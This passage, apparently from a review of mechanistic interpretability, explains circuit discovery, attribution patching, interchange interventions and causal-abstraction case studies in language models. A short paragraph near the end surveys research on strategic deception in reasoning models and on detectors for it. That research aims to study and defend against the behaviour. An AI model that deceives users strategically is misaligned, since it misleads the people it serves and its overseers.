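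### Pruning connections automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole network and moves backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming connections one by one. It replaces a connection's activation with one from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection permanently if

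D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ.

G is the full model, H is the part that remains so far, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the name task, ACDC kept only heads from the known circuit in one reported run, but it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low.

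ACDC is also likely to miss backup components. If either of two heads is enough, removing the first has little effect, so ACDC discards it and then keeps the second, which has become essential. The resulting circuit can therefore be faithful without being complete, and which head survives depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues found a case in which the order changed the result, and they report that the results also depend heavily on the threshold, the score and the corrupted prompts.

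### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching, proposed by Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss L changes when an activation changes slightly. If an activation is z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

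(z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to connections and kept those with the largest estimates. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. It matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by actual patching (R² = 0.27).

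The approximation assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from z to z′. Suppose the model's score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays flat. The activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the score by 2.5, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

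Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 1 at the points 1 and 2, and 0 at the points 3, 4 and 5. The average is 0.4, which gives an estimated drop of 0.4 × 5 = 2, close to the true 2.5. (Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' input vectors rather than a single activation, and usually takes five steps.)

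One comparison of plain attribution patching, EAP-IG and actual patching covered six tasks in GPT-2 small. When the model had to choose a verb to agree with "keys" or "key", plain attribution patching found completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 connections, because it left out the essential connection from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG included that connection, and its circuits were at least as faithful on every task. On the name task, however, both methods recovered only about 0.6 of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits found by actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

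Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by how many components it shares with a known one. A few missing connections can matter more than the overall overlap. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% of its performance on categories.

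### From a circuit to a causal model

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but a causal model must also specify what each part represents. The same heads and connections can fit several causal models. In the name task, the heads that detect repetition might pass on the repeated name itself, or only the position where it first appeared. The output is "Mary" in either case, and ablating the heads would damage the computation in either case.

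An interchange intervention can test whether the heads carry the repeated name's position or the name itself. The base is the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the source is "When Sue and Tom went to the store, Sue gave a drink to", where the repeated name comes first. If the heads carry the position, copying their output from the source into the base should make the model avoid Mary, the first of the two names, and answer "John". If they carry the name itself, the copied output is a signal to avoid "Sue", which gives the model no reason to answer "John".

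In a similar test, Wang and colleagues copied the output of the repetition-detecting heads from other sentences. When those sentences had the name at a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences had a different name at the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. This is good evidence that the heads mainly carry information about position. It is weaker evidence than a high IIA would be, because the test measured the average drop in logit difference rather than how often the model gave the name that the hypothesis predicts.

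The MIB benchmark treats finding circuits and finding causal variables as separate problems. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best at finding circuits, while DAS did best at finding variables. A researcher can therefore use a gradient method that takes little compute to narrow down where to look, then run interchange tests on the few components that remain. Circuits can also be made up of features learned by another network instead of whole heads, but they still need these tests.

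### Agents that propose and test explanations

Automated methods can now find circuits with little effort, so much of the work is interpreting them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists automated interpretability as one of six main research directions. In two other studies from 2026, researchers gave language models a known circuit and asked them to work out what its components do.

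Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could inspect attention, read off which words a component makes more likely, and patch activations using prompts it wrote. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to tell them apart, and repeated this until it reached an answer, which took 4.5 rounds on average. On six circuits from published studies, its explanations often matched the experts'. But it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to explain them in one go.

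A match with the published explanation is also weak evidence that the research succeeded. When asked directly, Claude could recite the heads of the name circuit and their roles without running any experiment. To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so the agent did use the evidence, though memory may have helped when there was less noise. Some disagreements also suggested that the experts had made errors. In another model, Pythia-160M, researchers had labelled one head a "previous token head", but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

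In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The training method was derived from interchange intervention training. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, states a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then assigns the component to one of five broad roles, describes what it does, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

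| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores overstate how well the models did, because one role accounts for 72 of the 163 components and always choosing it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models did only moderately well on them. On a sample of components, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong later, by designing tests that did not check the whole hypothesis or writing code that failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran. Newer models have replaced these, so the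 scores probably understate what such agents can do now.

Without a fixed procedure, an agent may skip the intervention. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

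They also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions for the small transformers. Several components in this circuit contain signs of the answer, but changing them has little effect. Gemini often described these components as causes.

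## What can be done with a hypothesis that is only partly right?

Most interchange tests on trained networks give scores well above chance but well below 100%, like the 77% and 68% for the position of the right answer in the multiple-choice task. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* what to conclude if 70% of swaps succeed. The explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading.

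Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show why a hypothesis is only partly right, because different failures can produce the same score. If a hypothesis holds on 84% of inputs and every swap involving any other input fails, IIA is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. It is also about 70% if swaps fail at random 30% of the time. The researcher should find out what distinguishes the other 16% of inputs in the first case, but no such group exists in the second. The same score could also arise because the network uses a different variable that happens to give the predicted answer for most pairs.

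Early studies looked for sets of inputs on which the hypothesis holds without exception, as does the clique measure of Geiger and colleagues. In their 2020 study of negation in BERT, they tested about seven million pairs at one location and found four such sets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of sets larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. The largest set contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so its examples were related rather than a random sample. But a single failed swap breaks such a set, and Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid.

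### Grouping inputs that can be swapped

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the idea into a procedure for diagnosing a hypothesis:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failures come from the explanation and not from the network.
2. Find an alignment for a high-level variable, for instance with DAS. An IIA between chance and 100% is a reason to continue.
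3. Connect inputs whose swaps succeed in both directions, as in the clique measure. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict an input's group from its features, and test it on new inputs.

Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that leaves the group most densely connected.

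The simplest test by Li and colleagues uses a known formula. Each input has six tokens, t₀ to t₅. The condition o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ differ, o₂ is true if t₀ and t₅ differ, and o₃ is true if t₁ and t₃ are the same. The answer, o₅, is (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the answers until it reached 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the network computes the answers, since the formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃) gives the same answer for every input.

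The analysis began with a deliberately vague hypothesis whose only variable was o₅. DAS found o₅ at the end of the network, as expected, but also at an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78. Among the inputs that the hypothesis explained well, "o₁ and o₂" was almost always false. On such inputs o₅ equals o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ looks as if it holds the answer.

A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the site holds only o₃, and the three conditions are independent and each true half the time. Swapping the site then has these results:

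| "o₁ and o₂" in base | "o₁ and o₂" in source | Share of pairs | Network's output | Predicted output | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | Source's o₃ | Source's o₃ | 100% |
| True | True | 1/16 | True | True | 100% |
| True | False | 3/16 | True | Source's o₃ | 50% |
| False | True | 3/16 | Source's o₃ | True | 50% |

The total is 13/16, or 81%, close to the 0.78 that DAS found.

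Li and colleagues then made "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable, o₄. DAS located it almost perfectly at one site and less well at an earlier one. When they grouped the inputs for the earlier site, o₁ was false for every input in the well-explained group, so they split o₄ into o₁ and o₂. In two rounds, they had recovered the full hierarchy from a hypothesis that contained only the answer. The near-perfect match for o₄ is also evidence for the original formula over its equivalent, which has no such variable.

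The second round is weak evidence by itself because if o₁ is false in both inputs, so is o₄, and swapping o₄ should change nothing. Separate DAS searches provide better support, as they located o₃ at the first round's site and o₁ at the second's. Li and colleagues also already had the labels o₁, o₂ and o₃ because they had written the formula, but on most tasks researchers would have to come up with the labels themselves.

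### Two diagnoses in language models

In the entity-binding task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had already shown that this works well only near the ends of a list. Li and colleagues found the same pattern using only the swaps. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the well-explained group was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last.

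A rule that admits only those four positions gave an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs connected. (A connection needs two successful swaps, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81.) A classifier trained on features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses an activation vector as many features, few of them active at once) selected a group with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs connected. Position in the list may therefore not fully determine where the hypothesis holds, although a classifier can also raise these scores by admitting fewer inputs.

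The other diagnosis concerns the language spoken in a city. Li and colleagues trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B to change the model's answer about language without changing its answers about country, continent and other attributes. IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%. The grouping produced a set of English-speaking cities and a set of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

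I'm wary of even that conclusion, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would score just as well.

 The entity-binding result is stronger, because its group covers four different positions and swaps between them should change the answer.

### Combining several causal models

Grouping inputs shows where a hypothesis fails. Pîslar and colleagues also use a different hypothesis for those inputs. Their combined model assigns each input to one of several causal models. That model's variables are active for the input, and the variables of the other models are empty.

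In one experiment, GPT-2 small was fine-tuned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. In between, it found X + Y more accurately than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use X but not Z when it processes Y. DAS found no partial sum with full accuracy, however, so the network does not seem to finish each step at the same layer for every input.

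One hypothesis scored 100% in every layer, namely that the subspace holds X + Y + Z. This is the trivial model. Its variable is simply the output, so it explains nothing about how the network gets there. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure two things. Faithfulness is IIA, and strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than the trivial one:

Strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

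Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to X + Y gives full strength but more failed swaps. The researcher chooses a point between these extremes by setting a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For each model, a greedy algorithm then collects as many inputs as it can without falling below that minimum. It assigns the largest set to its model and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs that no other model can explain go to the trivial model.

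In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than single models when the minimum was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

The second task was to evaluate expressions like "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, single models covered at most about half of the inputs at 100% faithfulness. One combination of models covered 75%. Under this combination, for some inputs the subspace holds the instruction to negate X or leave it alone, and for others it holds the result of following that instruction. Another combination covered 88%. Its second model also applies the outer "not" to X, as in De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y".

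These percentages should be compared with a baseline, which is the share of inputs that a subspace with no effect could cover. Each variable has only two values, so half of the inputs share a value, and swaps among them should change nothing. Such a subspace could therefore cover 50% of the inputs with one model and half of the rest with a second, for a total of 75%. Only the 88% is clearly above this baseline. The addition task is less affected because no value of X + Y occurs in more than 10% of the inputs.

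### Learning the high-level model from activations

All these methods need at least a rough hypothesis to start from. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn the high-level model directly from the network's activations. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, which become the high-level variables.

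Suppose factor Z₁ reads neurons a and b and affects neurons d and e, while Z₂ reads b and c and affects e and f. The neurons then influence one another as follows:

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no |
| b | yes | yes | yes |
| c | no | yes | yes |

Neuron a feeds only Z₁, so its row shows exactly what Z₁ affects. The row for c does the same for Z₂, and the row for b mixes the two. Neurons like a and c are called anchors. The method assumes that every factor has at least one anchor among the neurons that feed it and at least one among the neurons it affects.

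Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this factor structure, the model over its factors is an exact transformation of the model over its neurons for any distribution of inputs. With anchors, the pattern of influences determines which neurons each factor reads and affects, but not how the factors are numbered. The factors' values are harder to determine, because any reversible relabelling of them fits equally well. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, only its scale and zero point are undetermined.

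This kind of abstraction is looser than constructive abstraction. A neuron can belong to several factors, and fixing a neuron changes the rules of the factors it feeds instead of setting their values.

On artificial systems with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in the cases where theory allows a perfect match. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random mixtures of the true factors also score fairly high. In one set of six tests, the mixtures scored 0.64 to 0.70, while the learned factors scored 0.73 to 0.93.

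Saulus and colleagues trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to recognise numbers divisible by 6. They recorded ordinary activations and the effects of changing one neuron at a time, then fitted three factors to these data. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for concepts that should matter, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7.

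Most of the clear evidence concerns divisibility by 2, which had an average correlation of 0.80 with one factor. For divisibility by 3, the best correlation was only 0.06, although the non-linear measure gave 0.32. People check divisibility by 3 by summing the digits, but that sum scored only 0.16 on the non-linear measure. Divisibility by 5, which should be irrelevant, scored 0.14. The correlation of 0.37 for divisibility by 6 is about what a factor that only tracked even numbers would produce.

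The method also requires the right number of factors, which a researcher would not normally know. Saulus and colleagues compared the factors with concepts only by correlation. They have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as predicted, and leave this to future work.

### The risk of fitting exceptions

Almost any hypothesis can score 100% if researchers may drop the inputs on which it fails and score it on the rest. The partitions of Pîslar and colleagues are open to this objection because the algorithm chose and scored them on the same inputs. They are also lists of inputs rather than rules, so they don't predict which model would apply to a new input.

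The classifier in Li and colleagues' procedure helps guard against arbitrary lists of exceptions. They trained it on 80% of the inputs and tested it on the other 20%. A real boundary should let the classifier sort new inputs correctly, whereas an arbitrary list would give it no pattern to learn. For the city languages, it assigned 90% of new inputs to the right group. The split must separate inputs and not just pairs, or the same input could appear in both the training and test sets.

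Gur-Arieh and colleagues modeled entity binding by adding up three mechanisms with learned weights. As a similar precaution, they fitted the model on 70% of their data and kept the rest for validation and testing. The combined model scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

Trying many sites and groupings creates a related problem, because the best of many scores is partly luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 1,000 random swaps and a 5% error rate, the standard Hoeffding bound gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way. If the researcher picked the best of 120 candidates, the margin grows to about 6.5 points. Testing the final choice on fresh inputs makes this correction unnecessary.

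Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the rest, so they don't show how far a rule extends. The rule "the first three statements and the last" describes lists of ten, but it might not hold for lists of twenty. A group can also pass on held-out inputs only because the hypothesis predicts that its swaps won't change the answer, so each group needs enough pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change.

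## What has the method found in language models?

### A price range in Alpaca

Until 2023, researchers had applied causal abstraction only to small networks trained for a single task. Wu and colleagues then used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters. Asiaee credits them with making interchange interventions practical outside small controlled settings.

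Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca the price of an item and told it to say yes only if the price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Variable in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
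|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| The same, plus whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The whole range as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca therefore seems to compare the price with each limit. The first two hypotheses are compatible because, in the first, the upper limit is part of the rule for the output.

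The alignment also worked on new prompts. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the prompt or when the answers were "True" and "False". These checks matter because Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 in a network of the same design with random weights, where always predicting the most common label would score 0.66. The random network's alignments fell to 0 on the same checks.

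### Tracking what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies short stories with two characters. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer to what Carla believes her container holds is "coffee".

In the proposed algorithm, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. To answer the question, it uses the labels of Carla and her container to find the drink's label, "second", and then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". The obvious alternative is that the model fetches the word directly.

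To decide between them, the researchers used a source story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the final token's vector from the source story into the base story. If the vector holds the word, the model should output "tea". If it holds the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories. In Llama-3-70B, swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. So the model first identifies which drink to output and then retrieves its name.

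Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a label next to information it may need and another where it will use that information, and attention later matches the two copies. They found similar evidence in stories that state whether one character can see the other. Changing this fact should change the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying the activations of the sentence about visibility worked only in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the swaps worked only when made together, as we would expect if each replaced only one of two matching copies. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves in this step.

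### Finding one item among twenty

An order label may be enough for two characters, but in longer lists it works well only near the ends. To find out what else models use, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three hypotheses about how a model answers questions like "What does Tim love?" after reading a list of people and the things they love. The model might use the position of the right pair, the name in the question, or a direct pointer to the answer word, which they call the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, respectively.

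The researchers used prompts that separate all three. In the base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the final token's vector from the source into the base.

| What the copied vector holds | Prediction for the base |
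|---|---|
| The position, "second" | jam |
| The name, "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

With 20 pairs or triples in the list, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby positions, so the mechanism seems to locate the answer only roughly. The other mechanisms make up for this imprecision. The lexical one matters most when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive one when it comes first. Words cannot attend to later words, so in "Tim loves tea" the model cannot add information about "tea" to "Tim".

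"Pie" is also the source's answer, so the vector might hold the answer itself. To test this, the researchers gave the source an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the base. Swapping the vector at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but swapping one layer later did. The vector at the usual layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base.

The study covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but only two did all ten tasks. For long lists, the purely positional account predicted the model's probabilities less well (a score of 0.44) than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

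### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might move six steps around this circle. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

The main experiment is simple enough to repeat:

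1. Write prompts of the form "Q: What month is six months after August?", followed by "A:" on a new line. With 12 starting months and offsets from "one" to "twenty-four", there are 288. Keep those the model answers correctly, about 65%.
2. Draw 4,096 random pairs of these prompts. Use 3,584 for training and 512 for testing.
3. Work out the expected answer after each kind of swap. Suppose the base asks for one month after July and the source for three months after January. Copying the starting month should give February (one month after January), copying the offset should give October (three months after July), and copying the result should give April.
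4. For each of the three variables, train DAS on the vector at the final token, after the attention heads and again after the MLP in all 32 layers. Try subspaces of one to eight dimensions, starting within the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance. Use a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 16 and eight passes through the data.
5. Measure IIA on the test pairs.

Feucht and colleagues did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, using up to 16 dimensions for hours and addition. In every task, the inputs seemed to combine in the MLP of layer 18. The table shows IIA for the two inputs just before this MLP and for the result just after it.

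| Task | Starting value | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These scores may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the best subspace size by its test score. More importantly, the scores can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, which have the same inputs and final answer but differ on whether the model ever computes 14.

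To find out, the researchers combined the result subspaces for months and addition, then copied that part of the layer-18 vector from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt. If the model had moved around a circle, the copied part should hold February, or perhaps the number 2. Instead, it made the addition prompt produce the full sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. This figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, which the researchers can't fully explain. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though both correspond to September. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

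The model's mistakes also support the addition hypothesis. It was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of the time when it had to count past December. If the model were moving around a circle, both cases should be equally easy. On the month questions it got wrong, swapping its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the total into a month.

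Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The group with period 2, for instance, distinguishes odd sums from even ones.

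The evidence is weaker for weekdays. The sums came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5, and the researchers adjusted their predictions to match. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also studied only one model and did not explain how it turns 14 into February.

### Shortcuts for units and pronouns

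Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. To compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, the models seem to use separate heuristics for numbers and units. This is cruder than converting both quantities to the same unit, as a person probably would. Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were close, and in those cases one often has the larger number and the other the larger unit.

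They first tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer, using simple formulas based on different information. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, the formulas explained the following shares of the variation (R²). In close comparisons, one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference on a logarithmic scale | 0.69 | 0.02 |
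| Rough size of each length in a common unit | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

They then used DAS to swap in the difference between the numbers from one source input and the difference between the units from another. Across all the layers they report, these swaps had a higher IIA than swaps of the two lengths on a common scale or swaps of the original numbers and units.

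I think the two experiments support different parts of the conclusion. The high-level model in the DAS test adds the exact differences, which always gives the right answer, so DAS supports the choice of variables. The formulas provide the evidence that the language model uses those variables only roughly.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* also tests shortcuts. In one example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The correct answer is "they", but repeating the latest pronoun would give "she" and following the stereotype would give "he".

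Boundless DAS found a subspace for each of the three rules (memory, stereotype and repetition) in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, with best scores between 0.60 and 1.00. But the subspaces may not be three separate mechanisms. When the researchers tried each subspace on test sets designed for the other rules, the memory and stereotype subspaces did well or badly on the same sets, and only the repetition subspace was clearly distinct.

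A mixture of the three rules explains 91% to 99.5% of the behaviour of ten models. This figure measures the similarity between two sets of probabilities, not the share of answers predicted correctly. The memory rule alone scores between 70% and 98%. The researchers fitted the mixture to swaps of whole vectors, so its high score is not evidence for the subspaces that DAS found.

### Grammar across languages

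Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether models handle the same grammatical rule separately in each language. They tested four models, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, in fifteen languages. For example, they used DAS to find a single direction that, when swapped between "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", changes the model's prediction from "is" to "are". They then swapped the same direction in Italian sentences to see whether "è" became "sono".

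Such swaps worked across languages for verb agreement, pronoun gender and questions with "what". They had much less effect on unrelated words or on the other two constructions. The score was the change in the relative probabilities of the two words, so these results aren't comparable with IIA scores. At all nine sentence positions the researchers tested, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar.

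Swaps generally still worked when the sentences continued with words that had not appeared in training. This is evidence against another possible explanation for their success, that the model links translations of the same word. Boguraev and colleagues could not run this check for pronoun gender. The study provides good evidence for shared grammatical directions, but each hypothesis has only one variable with two values, so it reveals little about how the model computes whether a subject is plural.

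### Scale, long reasoning and deception

The largest model in these studies is Llama-3.1-405B, on which Prakash and colleagues repeated their belief experiments. Model size still limits which methods researchers can use. In the pronoun study, a full search with DAS required too much compute for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, so the researchers swapped whole vectors instead. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a related method on models as large as Gemma-3-27b. They approximate a model's vectors as combinations of words and their roles in a sentence, then edit the roles. After this edit, a network given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaves as if the lawyer were the clever one.

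All of these models have public weights, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Only the developer of a closed model could run such tests on it, because outside researchers can't change its activations.

The tasks are a more serious limit, because nearly all the prompts are short templates with a few changing words, and each high-level model has only a handful of variables. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closest to ordinary text by adding filler sentences between the items in their lists. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

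People can also write down candidate algorithms for all of these tasks. The results can still be surprising, since Llama does not count around the calendar and Qwen does not seem to convert units. But the researchers could discover this only because they had thought of an alternative to test, and Sasaki and colleagues say they can't rule out others.

Long reasoning is harder to study because the relevant information may be spread over many generated words. Sasaki and colleagues say they kept to short answers for this reason. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), tests on transformers that answered directly showed clearly which activations mattered for comparing and sorting. In transformers trained to write out their steps, the same tests found no clear pattern for comparing and sorting, but they did find one for a task that required combining two facts in sequence.

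Some researchers have intervened on models that reason in vectors instead of words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each step as a variable in a causal model and overwrites it to see whether the answer changes. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) copies the whole sequence of steps from one problem to another and reports that the answer shifts towards the first problem's answer. For reasoning in words, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds that features shared by the reasoning and the direct prediction have, on average, 88% of the effect of all the predictive features. These experiments show that the intermediate activations affect the output, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithm, because copying a whole chain of steps could transfer the answer along with the reasoning.

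Researchers have also studied deception. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes interventions that induce or suppress strategic deception in models that reason in words. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, covers detectors for false statements and components involved in refusing harmful requests. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a causal framework for studying deception. But switching a behaviour on or off doesn't show how the model produces it. To show that, researchers would need a high-level model with separate variables, such as what the language model represents as true and what it is trying to make the user believe, and prompts that change one without the other. Prakash and colleagues mention deception as a reason to look inside models, but their experiments concern only the beliefs of characters in simple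 stories.

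## How does this differ from probing, attribution, sparse autoencoders and text readouts?

Most researchers who study the internals of a large language model train classifiers on its activations, score which parts contribute to an answer, learn a dictionary of features, push activations in a chosen direction, or translate activations into text. They do not start with a hypothesized algorithm. Several of these methods have revealed things that nobody had thought to look for. But they support different claims from those an interchange test supports, and researchers often use evidence for one kind of claim to make another.

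### Association, intervention and counterfactual

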